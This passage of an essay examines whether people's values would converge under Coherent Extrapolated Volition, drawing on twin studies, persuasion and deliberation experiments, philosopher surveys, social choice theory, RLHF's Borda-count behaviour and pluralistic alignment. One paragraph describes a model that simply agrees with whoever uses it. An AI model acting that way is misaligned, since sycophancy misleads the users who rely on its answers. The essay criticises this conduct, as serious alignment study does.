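How much agreement the AI finds also depends on whose mind it extrapolates. Yudkowsky's main plan is to model each actual person in as much detail as necessary, but he mentions an "idealized generic human" as one possible fallback if that goes badly.

A generic human would have the mental mechanisms typical of the species, presumably with average settings. Because this is one mind, it might be muddled, but there would be no one for it to disagree with. The differences between people that twin studies and surveys measure would be left out before the extrapolation began. Starting from a generic human therefore assumes much of the agreement that reflection was supposed to produce.

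The average can also favor a choice that most people reject. Suppose again that people will harm others when their own gain is greater than the harm multiplied by the weight they give to other people's suffering. Three people have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, and an action would bring a gain of 35 and cause a harm of 100. The first two refuse, because they would need gains of more than 50 and 40, but the third accepts. Their average weight is about 0.30, so a generic human with that weight would need a gain of more than about 30 and would also accept.

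Predicting what actual people would value after more knowledge and reflection means starting from their differences, including the extreme callousness of some people with psychopathy. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky suggests that a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with other people if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them. Readers objected that many ordinary people might be willing to take a pill that made them care less, at least if it didn't harm them socially. One reader also asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, he would take a pill to change his orientation. An unusual trait isn't necessarily a mistake, so we can't use a description of the typical human mind to decide which differences reflection ought to remove.

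It is hard to extrapolate an infant's values without any reference to a typical human mind. A six-month-old's wishes may not include growing into an ordinary adult, and Yudkowsky notes that the child's genes and parents lead to that outcome. An AI that extrapolated only from what was already in the infant's mind might produce something very strange. If it assumed normal development instead, it would be relying on facts about the species.

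### Disagreements that may not be about values

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that people are too quick to attribute disagreement to different values. In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), he suggests that the September 11 hijackers might have differed from him mainly in their factual beliefs. If he had been certain that their form of Islam was true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising, he might have thought such an attack justified too. He accepts that they may also have placed no value on American lives, but thinks the attack alone doesn't prove it.

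Alexander's second argument is that people differ less than their stated principles suggest. Some Americans say that the government should help only its own citizens, yet support sending rescuers to Japan after a tsunami. Others say that foreigners matter as much as Americans, yet almost none of them want to spend the Medicaid budget on clinics in Africa, where it would do more good. Alexander imagines two men who both care more for their wives than for strangers and give a little money to Africa. One thinks his donation reflects his real principles, and the other thinks his preference for his wife does. They may consider each other moral enemies, although they feel and do much the same things.

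Alexander also thinks that people on both sides of such disputes have at least some of each other's instincts. He writes that about half of the American liberals who could not understand opposition to immigration in 2018 had opposed immigration themselves ten years earlier. Politics had changed which of their instincts were convenient to express, without giving them a new value.

This is good evidence that many moral disagreements are shallower than they seem, but not that people would agree after reflection. If convenience can decide which instinct a person turns into a principle, two people with the same instincts could settle on different principles and keep them. In Alexander's example, a liberal who came to support states' rights because the federal government opposed gay marriage might stick to that principle for life, even though she would have adopted the opposite one if the government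 had supported gay marriage.

He also accepts that some differences are real. He and a former girlfriend agreed on 99% of political and social questions, but she thought it morally good to create additional happy people and he didn't. They debated this about a dozen times without getting any closer to agreement. The question seldom matters in ordinary politics, but it would matter a great deal if an AI could decide how many people will ever live.

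### The extrapolated wishes of Vladimir Putin

In April 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tested optimism about human values on a harder case in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. He asks what Putin would want if Putin no longer had to fight to keep power, could learn any fact, and could make himself wiser. Habryka expects that Putin, like nearly everyone else, would want a world full of beings who are happy in recognizably human ways.

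Part of Habryka's argument is that a dictator who relies on a small group of supporters has to pay them off and crush his rivals, whether or not he enjoys it. Much of his cruelty might therefore stop once he was safe. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are, and that politicians reach the top mainly because they are competent.

Habryka accepts that some hatred might survive, but doubts that it would spoil the whole future. A man who hated Bob might torture him, but would need very unusual beliefs to want to torture trillions of copies of Bob. Beings that a ruler created only to admire him might not suffer. Habryka compares them to the ideal cow for meat production, which would be a mass of growing muscle and fat with no mind.

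Habryka concedes that humans might "radically diverge" as they reflect and change themselves. He compares a future shaped by Putin's considered wishes with one shaped by a random animal, an unsupervised AI or nothing at all. He would still prefer his own values to Putin's. His conclusion could therefore be true even if people's wishes never cohered. It supports the view that most human values are better than none, which is weaker than the claim CEV needs.

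Readers questioned even that claim. One argued that some people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that a religious zealot might want sinners to suffer in hell even after he stopped believing in God. A selfish ruler might also use most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court to terrorize. Habryka answered that a wish to terrorize people probably wouldn't grow with the available resources, whereas almost everyone wants children, who would eventually fill the universe. He was over 90% confident about Putin.

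A reply posted in May 2026 was more pessimistic. Its author guessed that between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others after gaining godlike knowledge and security, and that such people were more likely than others to reach positions of power. Others might destroy what most people value without being cruel, for instance because they believed that death gives life its meaning. One reader put the share who would want large-scale suffering at less than 5%, and argued that most religious and political hatreds depend on factual mistakes.

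Nobody in this exchange had data on what people want after such a transformation, so the percentages reflect little more than each writer's optimism. Differences in callousness make it unlikely that everyone would end up equally concerned for others. But a callous person may be indifferent to suffering without wanting others to suffer, and CEV could often work around indifference.

### Small differences with large consequences

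In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the arguments that make an AI's values seem dangerous wouldn't also apply to other people's. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. For example, a powerful AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever, and Yudkowsky would consider that future worthless. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it, or with a life of perfect experiences inside a simulation. If they would still be content after reflection, their values could be as bad by Yudkowsky's standards as an AI's.

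Two sets of values can lead to the same choices in everyday life but different ones in extreme cases. Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and then head for opposite ends of the map. Suppose one person counts suffering as heavily as happiness and another counts it three times as heavily. Both will support famine relief. But if an AI could create a vast population with 1,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering, the first person would value the result at 1,000 − 500 = 500 and the second at 1,000 − 1,500 = −500, even if they agreed on every fact.

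One participant in the discussion of *CEV: a utilitarian critique* writes that CEV could be bad by his own values if it made a future of paperclips less likely, because that future might contain far less suffering.

Carlsmith also questions whether reflection would make people's values more alike. Failed predictions can correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects consistent values that differ from everyone else's. Yudkowsky uses this contrast to explain why a more intelligent AI wouldn't automatically become kinder, and Carlsmith points out that it applies to humans too. He calls the idea that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

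Even identical values can conflict if they are selfish. If two brothers each want the family house for themselves, their minds may be exactly alike, and learning more won't make either want the other to have it. The same is true of parents who each put their own children first. A shared human nature could therefore include lasting reasons to disagree.

Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than an AI that wants only paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with absolute power over the universe. He doesn't conclude that humans are as dangerous to one another as such an AI. His argument is weaker against CEV than against giving one person absolute power. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to provide something like emergency first aid, not to push any goal to its extreme. But if Carlsmith is right, we have little reason to expect agreement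 on much beyond such basics.

### The order in which people reflect

A person's conclusions may also depend on whether she gains knowledge or control over her own mind first. The May 2026 reply to Habryka imagines Hitler gaining both in perfect form. If the knowledge came first, he might realize that the problems he blamed on Jews had other causes. If the control came first, he might fix his ideology in place so that no later fact could change it.

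A series of small changes can have a similar effect. If a woman accepts 100 changes that each reduce her concern for strangers by 1%, she will have about 37% of it left (0.99¹⁰⁰). She might have rejected that result if someone had proposed it at the start.

The 2004 paper's partial answer is to treat such differences as spread. The AI would consider many paths of reflection and act only on the wishes that most of them led to. This is cautious, but the more the order of reflection affects the result, the less the AI can do. Someone also has to decide which orders to include, because a path on which Hitler locks in his beliefs before learning anything hardly seems like reflection.

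In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. One dilemma involved killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterward. In a follow-up published in 2015, the effect persisted even when the researchers asked philosophers to take time to think about other versions of each case. The studies show that training in ethics doesn't remove the effect, but they were brief surveys, and years of reflection might still remove it.

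### When people learn the facts

Many experiments test a small part of CEV by giving people accurate information. The results vary by topic. In seven experiments reported in 2019, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told Americans the actual size of the immigrant population. Participants had usually guessed too high, and they corrected their estimates, but their attitudes toward immigration hardly changed.

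In 2015, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues found something similar when they informed Americans about income inequality. Participants became much more likely to see inequality as a serious problem, but their views on most taxes and benefits changed only slightly. Support for the estate tax, however, more than doubled when participants learned how few families pay it. Facts seem to change people's opinions most when those opinions depend directly on them, as when someone opposes a tax because she wrongly expects her family to pay it.

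In 1972, the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts, although he expected information to have less effect on people who wanted retribution. The criminologist Robert Bohm tested this over many years with students who took a semester-long class on the death penalty. Support usually fell by the end of the class. But when Bohm and his colleagues questioned former students two or three years later, their opinions had moved most of the way back. Perhaps they had forgotten what they learned, or the people around them had more influence than the class.

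Information can also change everyone's views without bringing them closer together. In experiments published in 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no sign that people who disliked the evidence shifted their views in the opposite direction. Coppock has since argued, from many such experiments, that information usually shifts supporters and opponents of a policy in the same direction by similar amounts. If average support is 70 out of 100 in one group and 30 in another, and new evidence lowers both by 5, the gap is still 40 points.

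Even two people who knew everything about how their values evolved could disagree about whether to trust those values. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. Someone who learned that she favors her relatives because this helped her ancestors spread their genes might decide to favor them less. But Yudkowsky writes that a physical explanation of why we care about something doesn't devalue it.

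### When people talk to each other

Discussion tests a different part of CEV, which is what people would want if they had "grown up farther together." In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters received balanced briefing materials, met in moderated small groups, and questioned experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them. For example, Republicans' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. A comparison group that didn't attend changed much less.

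David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got a very different result with 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Opinions within each group became more alike, but the Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart.

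The first experiment had a mixture of opinions, prepared materials and moderators, and the second had none of these, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But the contrast shows that discussion doesn't automatically produce general agreement. An AI that predicted how people would change by growing up together would have to decide who talks to whom and under what rules.

Moral arguments can also increase disagreement. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterward, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical. The arguments evidently persuaded some students, but they also left the first group more evenly divided, so two students chosen at random from it would disagree 49% of the time, compared with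 41% in the second. Disagreement would fall again if the arguments went on to persuade nearly everyone, so a short study can't show whether such a split is permanent.

### Professional philosophers

Moral philosophers come closer than most people to the kind of reflection CEV imagines, since many spend decades studying the arguments. They haven't reached agreement. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020, mostly in English-speaking countries. When asked which kind of moral theory they accepted or leaned toward, 37% chose virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Another 32% chose deontology, which focuses on duties and rules, and 31% chose consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. (Some chose more than one.)

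They agreed more on some practical questions. About 75% considered capital punishment impermissible and 18% considered it permissible, whereas 66% of US adults favored it for murderers in Pew's July 2026 survey. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months of pregnancy was permissible in ordinary circumstances. But they were almost evenly divided on eating meat. While 77% would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect experiences, 13% would enter it, as Carlsmith's friends would.

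Philosophers may agree about capital punishment for reasons other than reflection. They are more liberal than the general public, and people who already oppose the death penalty may be more likely to enter the profession. Their disagreements are also hard to interpret, because philosophers earn recognition by defending original positions, and none of them knows everything or has had centuries to think. But the survey counts against the hope that careful thought quickly leads people to the same values. People with similar educations who have read the same books end up with different theories, and often give different answers to practical questions.

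### An illustration of growing up together

If people had grown up farther together, they might disagree less while a larger share of their remaining disagreement went with genetic differences. The invented twin example shows why. Genetic differences accounted for 40% of the variance in severity toward criminals, the shared environment for 24%, and the non-shared environment and measurement error for 36%. Suppose everyone had grown up in equally similar families and communities, so that the shared environment no longer made people differ, and nothing else changed. If the variance was 100, it is now 76, and heritability is

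40 / (40 + 36) = 0.53

instead of 0.40. The typical difference between two people falls by about 13%.

Measurement error isn't real disagreement, so including it makes this change look smaller than it is. If error makes up half of the 36 units, the real variance falls from 82 to 58. Genetic differences then account for 69% of the remaining variance, and the typical difference between people falls by about 16%.

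The calculation ignores several factors. Twin studies measure the shared environment within one population, so the 24% leaves out most differences between countries. Growing up together would presumably reduce those too. The effects of genes could also change. A rebellious temperament might lead people to different politics in a more uniform world, and political knowledge may strengthen the link between genes and opinions, as the study of Minnesota twins suggested. CEV would also give people new information and arguments, which could create new differences.

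Reflection could also move the average, and this may matter more for an AI than the amount of variation. Suppose people support the death penalty when their severity score is above 50. If the average is 50, half of them support it, whether the variance is 100 or 76. But if reflection lowers the average to 30 and the variance is 76, only about 1% will support it. Almost everyone would then agree on this question, even though they would still differ in severity and most of those differences could be genetic.

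## Ways to combine values that still differ

If people would still disagree after years of learning and talking, an AI with one set of values would need a rule for combining theirs. It could act only on the values they share, add up what each person wants, or settle disputes by a vote or a bargain. Developers could instead let AI systems differ between users or communities. The best choice depends on how people differ as well as how much.

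### Acting only on what people share

A forum post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes using evolutionary psychology to define the shared part of human values. The proposal is meant for an AI that already wants to learn human values and needs to know what "human values" means. The post defines them as the evolved adaptations that affect which outcomes people prefer, from a sense of fairness to a liking for flowers. Everyone would count equally, because fairness evolved to cover all members of a social group, and world trade has turned humanity into one group.

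These adaptations would give only a partial ordering of possible outcomes, meaning that some pairs would have no ranking. For example, shared intuitions may rank human extinction below both a society that emphasizes individual freedom and one that emphasizes group cohesion, without ranking the two societies against each other. An AI could then aim for either society, as long as it avoided extinction.

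The proposal is most convincing for the largest decisions. Almost nobody wants an AI to kill everyone, and people who disagree about much else share an interest in avoiding irreversible choices they might regret. If all humans have the same complex mental mechanisms, this agreement should also last longer than a passing consensus.

But a shared core gives the least guidance where people disagree most. One reader replied that on questions where people can't each have their own way, politics looks more like a 50-50 split. Requiring unanimity would leave very little in the core. If each person had an independent 95% chance of preferring one policy to another, 100 people would all prefer it only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). So building a usable core means overruling some dissenters, and someone has to decide how many. The post leaves open what to do if 2–4% of people have gene variants that give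 them different values.

Evolution also gave people some values that few would want an AI to serve, such as the desire to dominate others and to favor one's own tribe. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* answers that in a world with nuclear weapons, people would do better to treat the whole species as their tribe. This answer relies on what people would want after thinking about it rather than on what they evolved to want. The post accepts that something like CEV is still necessary where evolved values fit modern life badly, as with the love of sugar. When a reader called the proposal a continuation of CEV, the author largely agreed but maintained that evolutionary psychology offers a clearer starting point.

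The author would also count some plasticity as part of the core. If people who grow up in danger reliably come to care more about cohesion, the definition of human values would include that rule. But two people whose values developed by the same rule in different childhoods would still disagree as adults.

### Adding up everyone's values

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding values up. He assumed that each person can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, and does so consistently. We can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Now suppose that an AI's choices are just as consistent, and that the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. Harsanyi proved that it must then act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities:

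W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

If the AI also prefers anything that some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive. These conditions seem mild, and the result is attractive because the sum ranks every outcome consistently and reflects how strongly people feel.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and we can't infer them from people's choices. Suppose one person prefers policy A to policy B by 10 points, and two others prefer B by 4 points each. A wins 10 to 8. If we halve the first person's numbers, she makes the same choices, but B now wins 8 to 5. We could put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but then someone who barely cares about anything would count as much as someone whose life is at stake.

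Harsanyi's argument also requires people to agree on probabilities. If they disagree about whether executions deter murder, a consistent AI generally can't respect every preference they all share. Reflection would help, since it should bring people's factual beliefs closer together even if their values still differ.

Adding up everyone's wishes means counting the cruel ones too. Harsanyi wanted to leave out sadism, envy and malice, but this requires a moral judgment that isn't part of the sum. Dale and Saad mention sociopaths and sadists as one reason to doubt that AI should follow human preferences at all.

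The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that utilities treat different kinds of values as the same kind of thing. He imagines a working mother who tells her household AI that she likes chocolate croissants, her baby's safety, promotions at work, criminal justice reform and going to Mass on Sundays. Utility theory has no basic way to distinguish these, although she might readily swap a croissant for a cake but refuse to trade her baby's safety for anything. Miller adds that such values differ in how heritable they are, how people acquire them and how much they change with age, so an AI that has information about a value's type should make better predictions.

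His point about trade-offs is a serious problem for a weighted sum. If a Muslim's refusal to eat pork has a finite weight, enough small pleasures will outweigh it. If it has an infinite weight, it will override everything else, including other people's sacred values. People do make some trade-offs that they call unthinkable. For instance, parents drive their children to parties, which slightly endangers them. But an AI that inferred from this a finite weight for a child's safety would have misunderstood how most parents think.

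### Voting

A vote doesn't require anyone to compare strengths of feeling. Whether it produces a stable result depends on the kind of disagreement.

Suppose five people must choose the prison sentence for a crime. Their favorites are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20 years, and each likes a sentence less the further it is from her favorite. The median, 5 years, will beat any other sentence in a head-to-head vote. The people who favor 5, 9 and 20 years will vote against any shorter sentence, and those who favor 2, 4 and 5 years will vote against any longer one. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

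The median also limits the influence of extreme views. The average of the five favorites is 8 years. If the harshest person asked for 60 years instead of 20, the average would double to 16, but the median would still be 5. People who differ only in how severe they are, and who care about nothing else, can therefore settle the matter by majority vote.

Other disagreements have no such solution. Imagine that a city must give its AI system one main aim: safety (A), freedom (B) or equality (C). The city has three groups of equal size. From best to worst, one ranks the aims ABC, another BCA, and the last CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever aim the city chooses, two-thirds of its people would prefer a particular alternative. If the city votes on two aims and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins,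 so whoever sets the order of the votes controls the result.

People don't need different concerns to end up in a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must decide how severely to punish crime and how much income to redistribute, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Writing severity first, Ann's ideal policy is (2, 2), Ben's is (8, 2) and Cal's is (5, 8). Each prefers whatever is closest to their ideal. The distances for three possible policies are:

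| Policy | From Ann's ideal | From Ben's ideal | From Cal's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (7, 4) | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Ann and Ben prefer (5, 2) to (5, 4), Ben and Cal prefer (7, 4) to (5, 2), and Ann and Cal prefer (5, 4) to (7, 4). Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. All three people have the same two concerns and differ only in degree, so even a complete set of shared mental mechanisms would not determine which policy an AI should choose.

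This is the usual situation. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that when policies differ on two or more dimensions, a stable majority choice generally requires people's ideals to balance almost perfectly around it. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when there is no stable choice, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

Large populations may come closer to that balance than small ones. If people's ideals formed a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution, the policy at its center would be almost unbeatable in a vote. Traits that depend on many small influences, as heritable ones usually do, often follow bell curves, so differences in them may be among the easier ones to settle by voting. But parties and religions draw people into clusters, and three clusters in the positions of Ann, Ben and Cal would produce the same voting cycle.

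### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one ranking of at least three options. He asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the ranking it produces never goes in a circle.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
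- Whether the result puts X above Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on how they rank anything else.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

No method of combining rankings meets all the conditions in Arrow's theorem, though some are easy to give up. The median works because it applies only to people whose preferences fit along a line. Harsanyi's sum avoids the theorem by including how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but this requires comparing feelings between people.

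### Bargaining

People can also look for a deal that benefits everyone. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of people's gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where d is the utility each person would have if there were no agreement. Nobody has to compare utilities between people, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves the best option the same.

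Using a product instead of a sum also favors equal outcomes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. A sum rates the two responses equally. For two people who would otherwise have nothing, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so Nash's rule picks the equal response.

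The main objection is that a bargain rewards people for the power they already have. If two people divide 100 units of wealth and neither gets anything without a deal, each receives 50. If one of them would keep 40 units without a deal and receives x with one, the product of their gains is (x − 40) × (100 − x), which is largest when he receives 70. With a powerful AI, it isn't clear what would happen without a deal. People might keep the lives they have now, or the country with the most computers might build an AI for itself. Since everyone has to gain from a deal, one person who hated every possible change could also block them all.

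Dale and Saad favor a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, delegates represent moral views in proportion to how plausible each one is, then negotiate and vote. This would give a voice to views with little political power, but someone would first have to judge how plausible each view is.

### What preference training does with disagreement

AI companies already combine people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual method assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer x to answer y is

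1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

where r is an answer's score. Since each answer gets a single score, the method treats disagreement between people as random error.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this procedure ranks answers the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. The match is exact only with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues explain that with a more restricted model, an answer that everyone prefers to another can still receive a lower score than the other.

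A Borda count breaks Arrow's condition that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on other options. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B. A wins. Now add C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, while B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other one head-to-head, as A would here. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice.

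The rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If A's three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the scores would be 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A would win after all.

Training can also make a model almost always give the answer that only a small majority prefers. Suppose 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B, and the model gives both equally often before training. The gap between their scores will be about 0.2. In the standard formula, the trained model will give A with odds of e^(0.2β) to 1, where β is how strongly training favors high scores. If β is 1, the model will give A 55% of the time, which matches the population. If β is 20, it will give A 98% of the time, and the 45% who prefer B will rarely get it.

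Averaging is most harmful when a minority cares far more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users gain 1 unit each from the change and 20% lose 10 each. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so users as a group are worse off even though most of them got what they wanted.

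The comparisons don't contain enough information to prevent this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that they can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility when people differ. Halpern and colleagues add that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences. In some simple models, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these populations.

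A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, without using the scores. In the example with the paraphrase, it would choose A. In the cycle of safety, freedom and equality, it would choose each a third of the time. A lottery like this may be fair when a chatbot answers millions of questions, but it would be a strange way to make a single grave decision, such as whether to execute someone.

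A result that is good for the whole population can still be bad for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a version of this method that limits the loss of welfare in each group, though developers must choose the groups in advance. In their experiments it did better than the ordinary version in every group, but the data were people's ratings of coffee and ratings written by a language model. Moral disagreements may be harder to handle.

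### Letting systems differ

Many disagreements don't need a common answer. A chatbot can mention faith to a grieving Catholic who may want that, and leave it out for an atheist who may not. Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to build systems that can accommodate such differences. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three aims with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model could present the range of views people hold, answer from a particular point of view when asked, or give each answer as often as people in some population do.

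A model can match a population's overall choices and still be wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped these percentages would still match the population exactly, because half of the whole population would choose A either way.

Giving each country its own system would not remove much disagreement, because most of the measured variation in values lies within countries. Systems would have to vary by user to fit people well.

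*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent every view across a population and still just agree with whoever is using it. The paper recommends that a model admit the limits of its perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that commercial pressure instead favors one way of responding for everyone, because companies want products that are consistent and easy to use at large scale.

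Separate systems also can't settle conflicts over things people share. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can each have a chatbot that respects their views, but the state will either execute a prisoner or not. If one user's system helps him harm someone, the victim also has a stake in how it works. Pluralism therefore needs common limits, and people disagree about those too. Pluralism reduces the number of questions that need a single answer, but many of the most important ones remain.

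### Asking the public

Companies have begun to ask the public about these limits and about how their models should behave by default. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organizers combined the rules with broad support across groups with different opinions into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. The method leaves out rules that divided people, because it selects for broad support.

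OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some rules in response and declined to change others.

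The 80% figure is probably too high as a measure of public agreement with the rules. OpenAI chose the questions, all the participants could read English, and the model that applied the rules had already learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI also acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that the same participants wrote or rated for judging answers to 986 questions. Some of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion says the answer should contain no religious commentary, and another says it should include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per question, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

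In a follow-up study, scores based on either version matched the crowd's overall ranking for about 75% of pairs of answers but individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time, so a summary that describes a crowd quite well can still describe many of its members poorly.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tries to combine values without counting votes for opinions. Participants described what they thought a chatbot should pay attention to in a difficult conversation, such as one with a user who wants advice about abortion. They then judged whether one value was wiser than another for that situation. The result is a "moral graph", in which arrows point from values to those judged wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't put their own value first.

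This is encouraging, because people with opposite views on abortion may agree on how to treat someone considering one. But they may have found the graph fair partly because it didn't settle whether abortion is wrong. Judgments of wisdom could also be circular, as votes can be, with A judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A.

Anthropic has since also consulted religious and philosophical thinkers. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about the character of its model, Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition. The company still decides which of the participants' suggestions to use.

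*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 21 language models with the choices of 15,000 people surveyed in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday questions. Some answers reflected traditional or secular values, and others emphasized security or self-expression. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of the human scores.

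The true gap is probably somewhat smaller. Each person's score came from about 14 choices divided between the two scales, so chance accounts for some of the variation among people. The study also found that preference training can miss a minority's values because none of the answers people choose from reflect them. When a model wrote four answers to the same question, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" increased that share to 60%.

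Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect more than 233,000 comparisons. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced another dataset, built from the Integrated Values Survey, and also reports that language models lean toward Western values. Better data will help developers learn what different people want, but not whose preferences should prevail when they conflict.

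### Whether the origin of a value matters

All these methods need to give people's values some weight. One could argue that a value with a strong genetic influence should count for either more or less than one a person has learned.

One reason to give more weight to values that people tend to develop whatever their parents and teachers tell them is that these values are less likely to result from manipulation. A government can teach children to worship its leader, and a girl who grows up hearing that she deserves less than her brothers may come to believe it. If an AI gave full weight to values instilled this way, it would reward whoever instilled them. Going against values that develop regardless of teaching may also be more painful, as the failure of communal sleeping in the kibbutzim suggests.

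The case for giving evolved values less weight rests on evolutionary debunking. Dale and Saad illustrate it with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that someone gave her a pill to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. If natural selection gave people a desire for retribution because it helped their ancestors survive, and not because retribution is right, the desire may be no better justified than her belief. A value that someone reached by listening to arguments and learning from experience looks more trustworthy.

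Debunking is hard to limit to particular values, however. People learn values with evolved mechanisms, so an argument that discredits everything evolution has influenced would discredit learned values too. Dale and Saad note that the most ambitious version of the argument would leave no values to give an AI. The philosopher Sharon Street argues instead that moral truths depend on people's own attitudes, in which case the evolutionary origin of those attitudes is no reason to distrust them.

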